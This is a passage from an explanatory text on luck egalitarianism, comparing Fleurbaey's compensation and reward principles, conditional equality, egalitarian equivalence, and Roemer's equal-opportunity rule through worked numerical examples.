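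Fleurbaey's idea of neutrality is something like diplomatic neutrality, where a country stays out of a quarrel whatever the two sides do. Policy A is not neutral in its effects, since people who make more effort do better under it. A neutral aim is not enough for Fleurbaey, because a utilitarian could adopt policy B without meaning to punish anyone. He thinks it sounds hypocritical for utilitarians to claim neutrality about people's ability to turn money into welfare when they systematically give more to those who are good at it.

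Neutrality in this sense can be wasteful. Giving everyone the same basket of goods would be neutral about their tastes, but many people would get things they did not want. Fleurbaey's solution is to give everyone equal incomes and let them choose what to buy. Kim's society has no such solution, and neutrality lowers the average outcome from 15 to 12.

A utilitarian can argue that if inequality between people with the same background doesn't matter, only the total matters. Fleurbaey answers that two distributions with the same total can still differ in how they came about, since one may involve taking money from people because of their tastes or effort. So a society could reasonably care about something besides the total, but it doesn't follow that staying neutral is worth losing 3 points of everyone's average outcome.

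The case for neutrality is strongest when people are responsible for their *preferences*. If z measured how much people enjoy what money buys, policy B would take money from those who enjoy it less. Fleurbaey finds it strange to tell someone that she is responsible for her utility function and so should have chosen one that gets more out of each pound. Telling students that a scholarship depends on attendance is much less strange.

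In *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, Vallentyne (2002) argues that justice does not always require people to bear the full consequences of their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*, he would let a government tax lucky gamblers to compensate unlucky ones, and would require it to do so if this made everyone's initial opportunities more valuable, provided people knew the rules beforehand. By similar reasoning, policy B might be fair if the government announced it in advance, since anyone could then choose the effort that leads to 27. The political philosopher Brian Barry had proposed calling neutral reward "the principle of responsibility", but Fleurbaey and Maniquet doubt that steeper rewards make people less responsible for what they do. Neutral reward therefore needs more justification than the idea of responsibility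 provides.

Another difficulty is that the liberal principle accepts whatever reward effort brings. If the formula were u = (x + y)z², policy A's transfers would still be 5 and 3, but the outcomes would be 6 and 54 instead of 6 and 18. The idea of responsibility doesn't explain why three times the effort should bring either three or nine times the outcome. In a real economy, the pay for effort also depends on demand, on how many other people offer the same work, and on property law, so even a government that leaves pay alone has helped to set it.

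In *How Interesting is the “Boring Problem” for Luck Egalitarianism?*, Lang raises a related problem with the example of Ernest, whose choices bring him X, and Bertie, whose choices bring him X + Y. Neither man controls what the other chooses, so neither is responsible for the gap of Y. Lang concludes that luck egalitarians need a baseline against which to judge people's results. Someone who ends up with 6 under policy A could have had 18, and someone who ends up with 3 under policy B could have had 27. Either set of options could serve as the baseline, so a luck egalitarian still has to say why one of them is right.

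It is easy to choose a reward for effort without noticing. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Adam and Claude have little talent, while Dorothy and Beatrice are talented. Adam and Dorothy make little effort and earn 10 and 20, while Claude and Beatrice work hard and earn 20 and 30. The encyclopedia's "luck-neutralizing" distribution gives 17.5 to Adam and Dorothy and 22.5 to Claude and Beatrice. Talent no longer matters, but Adam gains 7.5 while Claude gains only 2.5, and the reward for effort falls from 10 to 5. A liberal policy would keep that reward at 10 by transferring 5 each from Dorothy and Beatrice to Adam and Claude, leaving Adam and Dorothy with 15 and Claude and Beatrice with 25. According to the encyclopedia, other distributions might also neutralise luck.

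The same example also suggests a more basic doubt about rewarding effort. Suppose Adam is idle but would have worked hard with talent, and Beatrice works hard but would have been idle without talent. Claude works hard and Dorothy does not, whatever their talents. If society rewards actual effort, Adam can complain that he was unlucky, since he and Beatrice would have behaved alike with the same talents. If society instead rewards the average of people's actual effort and the effort they would have made with different talents, Claude gets the most and Dorothy the least, with Adam and Beatrice in between. Beatrice can then complain that she worked as hard as Claude. Society could avoid both complaints by holding people responsible for something only if they are also responsible for its causes, but then only equal outcomes, as in policy C, would seem to neutralise luck.

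This is a serious problem for responsibility by control. It matters less for Fleurbaey's responsibility by delegation, but he then needs another justification for the reward, such as the value of letting people run their own lives.

### Rewarding people who deserve it

A society could also reward effort on the ground that people who try harder deserve more. In 1990 Arneson still held that justice did not require correcting inequalities that came from people's voluntary choices or faults, a view close to liberal reward. His later view, responsibility-catering prioritarianism, comes closer to rewarding desert. Fleurbaey's chapter *Utilitarian reward* discusses Arneson's proposal as an alternative answer to the reward problem.

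Suppose that, on this view, a benefit counts in inverse proportion to the recipient's outcome, and half as much if the recipient makes little effort. The best policy then leads to outcomes of 4 for low effort and 24 for high effort. Poor people receive grants of 3 for low effort and 7 for high effort, and rich people receive 1 and 5. One more unit of grant is then worth 1 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 if it goes to someone who makes little effort, and 3 × 1/24 × 1 = 0.125 if it goes to someone who makes a lot, so the government cannot do better by moving money between them.

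The same calculation would lead to policy A if low effort did not reduce the weight at all, and to policy B if it reduced the weight to a third. Arneson's approach can therefore support very different rewards, and someone has to decide how much effort should count. His approach differs from the utilitarian one mainly in its reasons. In Fleurbaey's artistic fields, where money benefits the laziest people most, a utilitarian would give it to them, but someone who cared about desert would want to hold some back.

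Whether rewarding desert is compatible with compensation depends on what makes people deserving. If only effort counts, poor and rich people who try equally hard deserve the same, so the two are compatible. If people deserve a return on what they produce, those from rich families will often deserve more for the same effort, because they had more to work with. Vallentyne (2003), in *Brute Luck Equality and Desert*, thinks it matters little that desert conflicts with equal outcomes, since he finds equal outcomes implausible. He thinks it is more important to compare desert with theories that neutralise brute luck.

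Rewarding desert also brings back the problem of distinguishing effort from luck, since Arneson himself counts being born with a tendency to persevere as good luck. Liberal reward is less demanding because the government needs to know people's circumstances but does not have to judge their characters.

### Does neutralising luck lead to equality?

The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a more basic objection to luck egalitarianism, arguing that the aim of removing luck can neither specify what equality requires nor give us a reason to want it. Luck egalitarians often write as if that aim explained why a society should be equal.

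The encyclopedia illustrates her objection with two people stranded on separate islands. By pure luck, one island is fertile and the other is barren. A powerful outsider then dumps a shipload of fertiliser on the barren island, which makes the two people equally well off. Neither of them controlled either distribution, so their equality is as much a matter of luck as their inequality was.

The same is true of policy A. It gives everyone 6 units of family money and grant combined, but nobody is responsible for having 6. Metapsychology's review of *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge* quotes Hurley's conclusion that "there is no inherent connection between equality and neutralizing luck". It adds that Roemer uses "luck" in a different sense, so it would take some work to see how far her argument affects his theory.

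Hurley put the problem as a dilemma in her exchange with Arneson. If bad luck means having less than other people through no fault of one's own, removing it produces equality, but only because the definition already compares people with one another. If bad luck means being worse off than one could have been, removing it raises people to the positions they could have had, which may differ. For example, if one castaway could have landed on an island that produces 10 sacks of grain and the other on an island that produces 20, removing their bad luck would leave them with 10 and 20 sacks.

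One answer is that "neutralising luck" is shorthand for removing the *differences* that luck makes between people. The encyclopedia compares this to affirmative action for women, which can offset the effect of sexist discrimination on university admissions without removing the discrimination. On this reading, equality is the starting point, and luck only helps identify which departures from it are acceptable. Cohen similarly replied that extinguishing the influence of luck is too close to the definition of his egalitarianism to be an argument for it, just as promoting utility is no argument for utilitarianism.

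This answer clarifies what luck egalitarians want, but if they accept it, they must also accept that luck does not justify equality. In *Hurley on egalitarianism and the luck-neutralizing aim* (2005), Lippert-Rasmussen tried to keep more of the original argument and concluded that egalitarians should aim to neutralise only *bad* luck. That gives the outsider a reason to help the castaway on the barren island and leave the other alone. It is less clear why the help should stop exactly when the two are equal, since someone who only wanted to relieve hardship might stop earlier.

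Fleurbaey can reply that he derives equality from the compensation principle, not from luck. That principle requires equal outcomes for people with the same responsibility characteristics, and a separate reward principle governs everything else. This deals well with the first half of Hurley's objection. The aim of neutralising luck is not enough to decide between policies A, B and C, but compensation and liberal reward together select only A. Fleurbaey shows that different ideas of responsibility can supply some of the precision that Barry thought would have to come from other considerations, such as security and individual freedom.

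The reply does not answer the second half. Someone who sees nothing unfair in a rich person doing better than an equally hard-working poor person will not accept the compensation principle, and Fleurbaey cannot persuade them by repeating it. Impartiality alone does not establish the principle either, because a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally would still leave poor people who make little effort with 1 and rich people who make little effort with 3 if that raised the average to 16.

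Fleurbaey therefore needs an independent reason to care about equality, and his later appeal to equal autonomy is a better candidate than luck. Poor people who make little effort have fewer resources with which to run their lives than rich people who make little effort, and they could complain about this without appealing to luck. But equal autonomy might require only that everyone have a decent range of options, even if people who made the same effort still had different outcomes. Franzen (2024) asks in what sense luck egalitarianism is egalitarian at all. The question is fair, because policy B removes the whole effect of family background and still leaves some people with nine times as much as others.

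## Why do compensation and neutrality conflict, and which rules settle it?

Policy A satisfied both compensation and liberal reward because a grant could fully replace family money. But nobody can transfer eyesight or a happy childhood, so society has to give money instead, and how much that helps depends on what people do with it and what they care about. The two principles then usually conflict, and society has to give up part of one or the other.

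### The envy test

Dworkin used the envy test to compare bundles of resources. Fleurbaey and Maniquet apply it to a person's transfer and circumstances together. Let U(i; x, y) be the outcome that person i, with their own effort and preferences, would reach with transfer x and circumstances y. A policy passes the test if, for every i and j,

U(i; x(i), y(i)) ≥ U(i; x(j), y(j)).

In words, nobody would rather have another person's transfer and circumstances than their own.

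Any policy under which no one envies anyone else satisfies both compensation and liberal reward. Two people with the same effort and preferences would get the same outcome from any given transfer and circumstances, so if one of them did better, the other would envy them. Their outcomes must therefore be equal, as compensation requires. If two people had the same circumstances but different transfers, the one with less would envy the other, since everyone prefers a larger transfer. Their transfers must therefore be equal, as liberal reward requires.

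The result depends on what people compare. If they compared transfers alone, only equal transfers would pass, and a disabled person would get nothing extra. Only equal outcomes would pass if people compared transfers, circumstances and effort together.

### An example with no solution

Fleurbaey and Maniquet produce the conflict by changing the formula for a person's outcome from u = (x + y)z to u = xz + y, so that effort z multiplies the grant x but not family background y. For example, the grant might pay for lessons, which do more for people who practise. As before, y and z are each either 1 or 3, the four combinations are equally common, and the average grant is 4.

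Liberal reward requires one grant, *a*, for all poor people and another, *b*, for all rich people. Among people who make little effort, compensation requires *a* + 1 = *b* + 3, so *a* − *b* must be 2. Among people who make a lot of effort, it requires 3*a* + 1 = 3*b* + 3, so *a* − *b* must be 2/3. No pair of grants satisfies both equations, however large the budget is.

Comparing two people proves that no policy can pass the envy test either. A poor person who makes little effort envies a rich person who makes a lot of effort, unless the poor person's grant exceeds the rich person's by at least 2. But the rich person envies the poor one if the difference is more than 2/3.

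A government that cares only about compensation can still achieve it. For example, among people who make little effort, it could give 5 to the poor and 3 to the rich, so that both reach 6. Among people who make a lot of effort, it could give 4.33 to the poor and 3.67 to the rich, so that both reach 14. But poor people who make little effort then get 0.67 more than poor people who make a lot, while rich people who make little effort get 0.67 less than rich people who make a lot.

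Poor people who make a lot of effort could object that their effort is no reason to give them a smaller grant. It also seems odd to give people extra money because their low effort makes each pound less useful, if they are responsible for that low effort. But if society gave idle poor people less, they would do worse than equally idle people from rich families, and only because of their families.

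The same formula can describe preferences. Suppose z measures how much people care about money compared with a natural gift y, such as hearing. One deaf person might love music and consider deafness a terrible loss, while another loves chess and hardly minds. Full compensation gives the music lover more, to bring them level with hearing music lovers. One objection, which Fleurbaey and Maniquet trace to the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, is that society should have one consistent view of how bad deafness is, and full compensation accepts two. A defender of compensation could answer that deafness really is worse for the music lover.

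### When the principles agree

The two principles are compatible when the same amount of money makes up for bad circumstances whatever people's effort or preferences. Under the earlier formula, a poor person always needed 2 more than a rich person. Similarly, Ben always needed 20 extra marks to match Ana's score for the same hours of study. If Ana's tutor made each of her hours worth three marks instead of two, Ben would need 25 extra marks at five hours a week and 35 at fifteen.

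Fleurbaey and Maniquet consider cases where a person's outcome is their transfer x plus an income that depends on their circumstances y and effort z, so that u = x + v(y, z). They show that an allocation rule can satisfy both principles in every population if and only if v is *additively separable*, meaning that v(y, z) = g(y) + h(z). Take two backgrounds, y and y′, and two levels of effort, z and z′. Liberal reward requires the transfer to people from background y to exceed the transfer to people from y′ by the same amount, D, at both levels of effort. Compensation requires D = v(y′, z) − v(y, z) and also D = v(y′, z′) − v(y, z′). Both equations hold only if background makes the same difference to income at either level of effort.

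Real incomes are unlikely to meet this condition, because a good school or a well-connected family often makes each hour of work more productive. Suppose *y* is an hourly wage of 1 or 3, depending on family background, and *z* is one or three hours of work. Then *u* = *x* + *yz*. To reach the same *u*, a low-wage person needs 2 more *x* than a high-wage person if both work one hour, but 6 more if both work three.

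A society might avoid the conflict by defining neutrality in percentages. In *Equality and responsibility*, Bosmans and Öztürk (2021) distinguish absolute reward, which preserves the gap in pounds between people with the same circumstances, from relative reward, which preserves the ratio. Relative reward is compatible with compensation if v(y, z) = g(y)h(z), as when income is the wage times hours worked. For example, poor workers might earn 1 for one hour and 3 for three hours, while rich workers earn 3 and 9. If the government doubles poor workers' pay and takes a third of rich workers' pay, everyone earns 2 for one hour and 6 for three. The taxes cover the subsidies, and three hours still pay three times as much as one.

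But this is a different idea of neutrality. A rich worker who goes from one hour to three produces 6 more and gets 4 more, while a poor worker who does the same produces 2 more and also gets 4 more. Anyone who thinks people should neither gain nor lose from someone else's effort would object to both results.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet show that compensation can conflict even with a weaker form of absolute neutrality. This form requires only that people with the same circumstances not be on opposite sides of the average, not that they receive equal transfers. We can picture their example as two people with a gift for sport and two with a gift for music. In each pair, one person cares more about the activity they are good at, and the other cares more about the one they are bad at. Someone whose gift does not match their taste needs 25 per cent more money to reach the same outcome as someone with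 the same taste and the matching gift.

Suppose the average transfer is 1. If the gifted athlete who loves sport gets at least 1, the gifted musician who loves sport must get at least 1.25. The musician who loves music must then get at least 1, so the athlete who loves music must get at least 1.25. These transfers total at least 4.5, which exceeds the budget of 4. If the athlete who loves sport gets less than 1, the same reasoning in reverse leaves some of the budget unspent.

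### Keeping neutrality: conditional equality

*Conditional equality* fully satisfies liberal reward but only partly satisfies compensation. Society picks a reference level of effort and sets transfers so that everyone would reach the same outcome if they all made that effort. In the lessons example, Fleurbaey and Maniquet use a reference of 2, halfway between the two actual levels. Equal outcomes at that level require 2*a* + 1 = 2*b* + 3, so the poor get *a* = 4.5 and the rich get *b* = 3.5. Anyone who made an effort of 2 would then reach 10.

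But nobody in the example makes an effort of 2. Among people who make little effort, the poor reach 5.5 and the rich 6.5, so the policy undercompensates the poor. Among people who make a lot of effort, the poor reach 14.5 and the rich 13.5, so the policy overcompensates the poor.

The choice of reference determines who is compensated exactly. With a reference of 1, the poor would get a grant of 5 and the rich a grant of 3. Compensation would be exact among people who make little effort, but among those who make a lot, the poor would reach 16 and the rich 12. With a reference of 3, compensation would be exact among people who make a lot of effort, but among those who make little, the poor would reach 5.33 and the rich 6.67.

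### Keeping compensation: egalitarian equivalence

*Egalitarian equivalence* fully satisfies compensation but only partly satisfies neutrality. Society picks a reference background and makes each person exactly as well off as they would be with that background and a common transfer, *t*. The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler devised the original criterion for other problems of fair division.

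We can apply this rule to the lessons example ourselves. If the reference background is 1, poor people already have it, so their grant is *t*. A rich person who makes little effort needs a grant *x* such that *x* + 3 = *t* + 1, so *x* is *t* − 2. For a rich person who makes a lot of effort, 3*x* + 3 = 3*t* + 1, so *x* is *t* − 2/3. The four grants average *t* − 2/3, and the budget allows an average of 4, so *t* is 4.67. If the reference background is 3, the same steps give a *t* of 3.33. Each cell of the table shows the grant and then the outcome.

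| Group | Conditional equality, reference effort 2 | Egalitarian equivalence, reference background 1 | Egalitarian equivalence, reference background 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, low effort | 4.50 → 5.50 | 4.67 → 5.67 | 5.33 → 6.33 |
| Poor, high effort | 4.50 → 14.50 | 4.67 → 15.00 | 4.00 → 13.00 |
| Rich, low effort | 3.50 → 6.50 | 2.67 → 5.67 | 3.33 → 6.33 |
| Rich, high effort | 3.50 → 13.50 | 4.00 → 15.00 | 3.33 → 13.00 |
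| Average outcome | 10.00 | 10.33 | 9.67 |

Under egalitarian equivalence, people who make the same effort reach the same outcome, but grants can depend on effort. With a reference background of 1, all poor people get the same grant, while rich people get 1.33 more if they make a lot of effort. With a reference background of 3, all rich people get the same grant, while poor people get 1.33 less if they make a lot of effort. The rule is therefore neutral about effort only among people with the reference background. Similarly, conditional equality compensates exactly only among people who make the reference effort.

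### The axioms behind each rule

In this literature, an axiom is a condition that a rule must satisfy in every possible population. In *Three Solutions for the Compensation Problem* (1995), Fleurbaey showed that conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence mirror each other. In *Redistribution and compensation* (1996), Fleurbaey and Bossert studied which axioms single out each rule when incomes depend on people's characteristics.

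We can use the formula u(i) = x(i) + v(y(i), z(i)) again, with transfers that add up to zero. Two axioms lead to conditional equality with a fixed reference effort z*:

- *Independence:* transfers depend only on circumstances, so x(i) stays the same for everyone if people's efforts change.
- *Equal outcomes at the reference:* if z(i) = z* for everyone, then u(i) = u(j) for every i and j.

The proof starts from the case where everyone makes the reference effort. In that case, the second axiom fixes each person i's transfer as the average of v(y(j), z*) over the whole population, minus v(y(i), z*). By independence, the transfers stay the same when people make their real efforts instead.

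Egalitarian equivalence with a fixed reference background y* follows from the mirror images of these axioms:

- *Solidarity:* if people's circumstances change but their efforts do not, everyone's outcome rises or falls by the same amount.
- *Equal transfers at the reference:* if y(i) = y* for everyone, then x(i) = x(j) for every i and j.

If everyone has the reference background y*, all transfers are zero and person i's outcome is v(y*, z(i)). Under solidarity, restoring people's real backgrounds can change these outcomes only by a common amount, *c*. So u(i) = v(y*, z(i)) + *c*, and the budget determines *c*.

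In a population of 100, suppose one person's income before transfers rises by £1,000. If it rises because she works more, then under independence she keeps all of it and everyone else's transfer stays the same. If it rises because her circumstances improve, everyone, including her, gets £10 under solidarity. Many people would probably like both results, but a rule can guarantee both only if incomes are additively separable in effort and circumstances.

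Solidarity resembles Rawls's proposal to treat "the distribution of natural talents as a common asset". Independence is harder to defend in full, because it prevents society from using people's own preferences to judge how serious a handicap is. If everyone in a country came to care more about music, a conditional-equality rule with a fixed reference would still give deaf people the same transfer.

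Another pair of results brings out the choice more clearly. Both rules satisfy *consistency*, which means that if a rule divides money across a whole country, it would divide any region's share among the region's residents in the same way. Beyond that, Fleurbaey and Maniquet need only two weak axioms to single out each rule:

| Rule | If everyone has the same circumstances | If everyone makes the same effort |
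|---|---|---|
| Conditional equality | Equal transfers, whatever the circumstances are | Equal outcomes, but only at the reference effort |
| Egalitarian equivalence | Equal transfers, but only at the reference background | Equal outcomes, whatever the effort is |

Restricting a principle to a reference value can have odd effects. Suppose everyone in the lessons example makes a lot of effort, so any inequality comes from background. Conditional equality with a reference effort of 2 would still put the poor ahead, by 14.5 to 13.5. Or suppose everyone is rich, so nobody has a disadvantage to make up for. Egalitarian equivalence with a reference background of 1 would still give 3.33 to people who make little effort and 4.67 to people who make a lot.

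Society could prevent both results by tying the reference to the population, for instance by using its average effort or background. But under conditional equality, one person's grant could then change because others started working harder, which independence rules out.

### Why neither rule compares satisfaction

Unlike utilitarianism, neither conditional equality nor egalitarian equivalence requires a common scale for judging whether another pound would do more for one person than for another. Suppose we double the recorded outcome of everyone who makes little effort, so that u = 2(x + y) for them. To find a rich person's grant under egalitarian equivalence, we solve 2(x + 3) = 2(*t* + 1), which gives the same answer as before. Conditional equality is also unaffected, because it judges everyone's transfer and circumstances by a single reference function.

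Compensation compares outcomes only between people with the same effort and preferences, who therefore share the same function. Fleurbaey and Maniquet begin with a model in which everyone's utilities are fully comparable and find, "somewhat paradoxically", that the main rules do not use this information. They explain that the aim is to equalise combinations of transfers and circumstances, which does not require knowing who is happier.

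The formal model doesn't settle whether to compensate people who are miserable through no fault of their own, because society can count a tendency to depression as a circumstance and include it in *y*. Dworkin and Cohen's disagreement about tastes is therefore about what belongs in *y* and what belongs in *z*, and both could use either rule.

The income measure that ranked Farah below Gus applies egalitarian equivalence, with good health as the reference. It used the amount of money each would give up to be healthy, without comparing how unhappy they were.

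The rules need these amounts of money, however, and not only a ranking of circumstances. Three people might rank blindness, deafness and paralysis so that two think blindness is worse than deafness, two think deafness is worse than paralysis, and two think paralysis is worse than blindness. A majority vote then cannot determine who should get the largest transfer.

Yohei Sekiguchi's *Compensation and Responsibility: General Impossibilities and Possibilities* (2009) proves a general version of this, modelled on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Suppose a rule gives more to anyone whom everybody considers worse off in their circumstances, and whether one person gets more than another depends only on how people rank those two people's circumstances. If there are at least three possible circumstances and people can rank them in any way, one person's ranking must decide who gets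 more. The problem disappears if the rule can also use how much worse each person thinks one circumstance is than another. Sekiguchi calls this comparing utilities between people, but in his model a unit of utility is worth one unit of money to everybody, so the comparison is between sums of money.

### What the reference decides

The choice of reference determines how well effort pays. In the wage example, u = x + yz, with an average grant of 4, egalitarian equivalence with a reference wage of 1 leaves everyone who works one hour with 7 and everyone who works three hours with 9. With a reference wage of 3, they end up with 5 and 11. Everyone in effect earns the reference wage for additional hours, whatever their own wage is. The higher reference therefore benefits people who work a lot at the expense of those who work little.

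According to Fleurbaey and Maniquet, the economists Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden looked for principles to settle the matter. Cappelen and Tungodden showed that if background raises the return to effort, the axiom that extra effort should never hurt other people selects the least productive background as the reference. The opposite axiom, that extra effort should never benefit other people, selects the most productive one.

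In the wage example, with a reference wage of 1, a rich worker who adds two hours produces 6 more but gets credit for only 2, and everybody shares the remaining 4. With a reference wage of 3, a poor worker who adds two hours produces 2 more but gets credit for 6, so others have to contribute 4. The first axiom seems more attractive, since it is hard to see why people should lose money because a poor neighbour works longer. But it leaves a rich worker with little more than a third of what she produces in her extra hours, which someone who values neutrality would find hard to accept.

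Choosing the reference effort in conditional equality also requires a judgement. In the wage example, the poor get 2 more than the rich if the reference is one hour, and 6 more if it is three. In the lessons example, a higher reference effort reduces the difference from 2 to 2/3. Raising the reference effort therefore increases the extra amount the poor get when effort widens their disadvantage, and reduces it when effort makes the grant more useful.

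The choice of reference also affects which of the poor gain. With a reference of two hours in the wage example, the poor get 6 and the rich get 2. The poor who work one hour then end up with 7, more than the rich who work one hour, while the poor who work three hours end up with 9, less than the 11 of the rich who work three hours. The lessons example had the opposite pattern. Poor people who work long hours could complain that their low wage, for which they are not responsible, limits what they gain from effort.

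### Avoiding a single reference

Society could use each person's characteristics in turn as the reference and average the resulting transfers. In the lessons example, *average conditional equality* gives every poor person 4.67 and every rich person 3.33. *Average egalitarian equivalence* leads to the policy that fully compensated everyone, with outcomes of 6 and 14.

These rules keep the main strengths of the original rules and avoid their odd results in uniform populations. Average conditional equality gives equal transfers to people with the same circumstances, and it gives everyone equal outcomes if they all make the same effort. When outcomes are income plus transfers, average egalitarian equivalence gives equal outcomes to people who make the same effort, and it gives everyone equal transfers if they all have the same circumstances.

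Averaging still involves an ethical judgement, because it gives more influence to more common characteristics. If nine in ten people made little effort, average conditional equality would depend mostly on how background affects people who make little effort. Fleurbaey and Maniquet note that society could give minority preferences more weight, or less, without treating anyone differently because of who they are.

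Other rules allow some envy but try to limit it. One selects the policy with the fewest cases of envy among "balanced" policies, in which each person envies as many people as envy them. Another minimises the largest top-up that anyone would need to stop envying others. In the lessons example, a poor person who makes little effort needs a difference of at least 2 from a rich person who makes a lot to avoid envy, while the rich person needs it to be at most 2/3. A difference of 4/3 leaves each of them 2/3 short, and no policy can make the largest shortfall smaller. Average conditional equality happens to achieve this, while conditional equality with a reference of 2 leaves the poor person 1 short.

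A third approach builds on Van Parijs's idea of "undominated diversity", which is meant to prevent cases where everyone agrees that one person is worse off than another. This aim is modest, because if even one person in a large society would rather be deaf than have poor sight, that may justify giving deaf people no more than people with poor sight. The version that Fleurbaey and Maniquet discuss is therefore meant to prevent such agreement within smaller groups as well.

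All the averaged rules require knowing what people would earn with characteristics they do not have. Bosmans and Öztürk also study two simpler versions that use only observed incomes. One gives each person the average income of everyone who makes the same effort. The other keeps the income differences within each background but makes average income the same across backgrounds.

Suppose Leo comes from a poor family, works little and earns 10. Mia comes from a rich family, works as little as Leo and earns 20. Nils comes from a rich family, works hard and earns 30. The first rule gives Leo and Mia 15 each and Nils 30. Nils pays nothing because there is no hard-working person from a poor family to compare him with. The gap between him and Mia therefore grows from 10 to 15, although they have the same background.

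The second rule gives Leo 20, Mia 15 and Nils 25. The averages for the two backgrounds are equal, and Mia and Nils each pay 5. But Leo ends up with more than Mia although they make the same effort, because Nils's effort raised the average for rich families. Bosmans and Öztürk recognise this problem and also consider a weaker rule, which requires equal averages only when effort has the same distribution in every background.

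Comparing averages is an *ex ante* approach, since it judges people's prospects before their effort is known. Compensation as Fleurbaey defined it is *ex post*, because it compares the results of people who have made the same effort. Ex ante compensation is compatible with liberal reward. In the lessons example, satisfying both leads to grants of 4.5 and 3.5 and an average outcome of 10 for both backgrounds, so someone who cares only about prospects has no conflict to resolve. But poor people who make little effort still do worse than rich people who make little effort, and they may not be consoled that hard-working poor people do better than hard-working rich people.

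The conflict also matters for measuring inequality, because an income gap can be unfair for two reasons. In *Failure to compensate or failure to reward?*, Bosmans, Dormans and Öztürk (2025) split measures of unequal opportunity into a compensation part, for inequality between people with different circumstances, and a reward part, for incomes that don't reflect the market's return to effort. They found that the compensation part is a utilitarian measure, although the overall measures follow the liberal idea of reward.

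### How much can axioms settle?

In *Fairness, Responsibility, and Welfare*, Fleurbaey uses impossibility results to identify the ethical options, then looks for reasonable compromises. Recent work suggests that adding axioms can greatly narrow these options, but sometimes with serious drawbacks.

Further axioms can fix the reference in egalitarian equivalence. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) studies how to allocate identical objects among people who may have to pay for them. Suppose the allocation must be efficient and egalitarian-equivalent, nobody may end up worse off than with nothing, and nobody may receive a subsidy. Outside a special class of preferences, the only possible reference is then to get no object and pay nothing. Everyone who gets an object must pay exactly what it is worth to them, so the allocation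 is equal but nobody gains from it. The model doesn't divide people's characteristics into circumstances and responsibility, so the result does not carry over directly to taxes and transfers.

In *Proportional redistribution*, Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2025) consider a society in which each person has an income and a level of need. They require a redistribution rule to meet some basic conditions, such as treating people with the same income and needs equally, and three further ones. No group should be able to gain by reshuffling incomes and needs among its members, redistributing a second time should change nothing, and a person with no income and no needs should get nothing. Only two rules meet all these conditions. One leaves incomes unchanged, and the other divides total income in proportion to need. If two people earn 30 and 10 and have needs of 1 and 3, the first rule leaves them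 with 30 and 10, and the second gives them 10 and 30. Without the condition about redistributing twice, mixtures of the two rules are also possible.

The authors regard this as strong support for the proportional rule. It seems less decisive if people are partly responsible for their incomes, because the model doesn't include effort. If the first person earned 30 by working three times as long, the proportional rule would ignore the extra work. *Rawlsian equity* (2026) also uses a compensation axiom with no variable for responsibility, in its case to assign indivisible objects. It shows that the axiom is needed, because without it the other conditions would also allow a rule that gives each object to the person who ranks it higher.

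In *Is Equal Opportunity Different from Welfarism?*, Gabriel Carroll (2025) examines whether equal opportunity in allocating resources differs from welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters in judging a policy. According to *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026), he identifies the conditions under which the two coincide.

Wienand and colleagues themselves take the ex ante approach and avoid the conflict by dropping liberal reward. They group people by circumstances, measure each group's prospects by its average utility, and derive from their axioms a formula for the welfare of the whole society:

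V = −(1/θ) ln(Σ q(s) e^(−θU(s))).

Here q(s) is the share of the population in group *s*, U(s) is the group's average utility, and θ measures how much society dislikes unequal opportunity. If judgements must also be unaffected by the scale of incomes, utility has to be the logarithm of income.

In their example, a fifth of people have rich parents and a 90 per cent chance of earning $2 instead of $1, while the rest have a 40 per cent chance, so half of the population earns $2. If everyone had a 50 per cent chance, V would be 0.347 for any θ. With the unequal chances, V is 0.338 when θ is 1 and 0.299 when θ is 10. The axioms determine the form of the penalty for unequal opportunity, but society still has to choose θ. When they applied the formula to American birth cohorts and regions, few of the rankings held for every plausible value of θ.

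## How does Roemer's rule for equal opportunity differ from Fleurbaey's?

Conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence both depend on what people would achieve with an effort or a background they do not have, which a government cannot observe. In the 1990s Roemer proposed a rule that requires much less information. Roemer and Trannoy describe it as an algorithm for finding the policy that equalises opportunities for a given objective, such as income or health. It has four steps:

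1. Society lists the circumstances for which it does not hold people responsible, and divides the population into *types*. Everyone in a type has the same circumstances.
2. Within each type, society ranks people by effort. Someone who tries harder than 70 per cent of their own type has a rank of 0.7.
3. For each possible policy, society finds the worst outcome that any type gets at each rank.
4. Society averages these worst outcomes over all the ranks, and chooses the policy with the highest average.

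If v(t, π) is the outcome of people in type *t* at rank π, a policy's score is

∫₀¹ min_t v(t, π) dπ.

The policy that does most for the worst-off among people who hardly try may do little for the worst-off among people who try very hard. Since a government can have only one policy, Roemer compromises by averaging across ranks of effort, giving each rank the same weight.

Roemer uses ranks because he thinks people's effort partly results from their circumstances. Suppose five pupils come from homes like Ana's, and five, including Carl, come from homes where nobody saw the point of school. As before, Ana's home is worth 60 marks and Carl's 40, and each weekly hour of study adds two marks.

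| Rank within type | Carl's type: hours → mark | Ana's type: hours → mark |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 → 42 | 3 → 66 |
| Second | 2 → 44 | 5 → 70 (Ana) |
| Middle | 3 → 46 (Carl) | 8 → 76 |
| Fourth | 5 → 50 | 10 → 80 |
| Highest | 9 → 58 | 14 → 88 |

Carl studies less than Ana but has a higher rank, because he is in the middle of his type and she is second from the bottom of hers. Roemer would compare Carl with the middle pupil in Ana's type, who studies eight hours and gets 76, and would regard the whole gap of 30 marks as unfair. Someone who compared pupils by hours would match Carl with the pupil in Ana's type who also studies three hours and gets 66, and would object to only 20 marks. The other 10 marks come from the middle pupil's five extra hours, which Roemer attributes to the difference between the homes.

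Governments rarely know how hard people try, so Roemer later ranked people by their outcomes instead. As Alain Trannoy explains in his progress report on the field, if only circumstances and effort affect an outcome, a person who does better than someone else with the same circumstances must have tried harder. But this method also counts luck, and any circumstance missing from the list, as effort. Hild and Voorhoeve (2004), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Dominance*, add that innate ability counts as effort too when a study sorts people only by their parents' education. They think "effort" is the wrong word for such a mixture.

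### Judging prospects or results

In 1993 the economist Dirk Van de gaer proposed a rule that takes the same steps in a different order. He first averages the outcomes within each type, and then judges a policy by the type with the lowest average:

min_t ∫₀¹ v(t, π) dπ.

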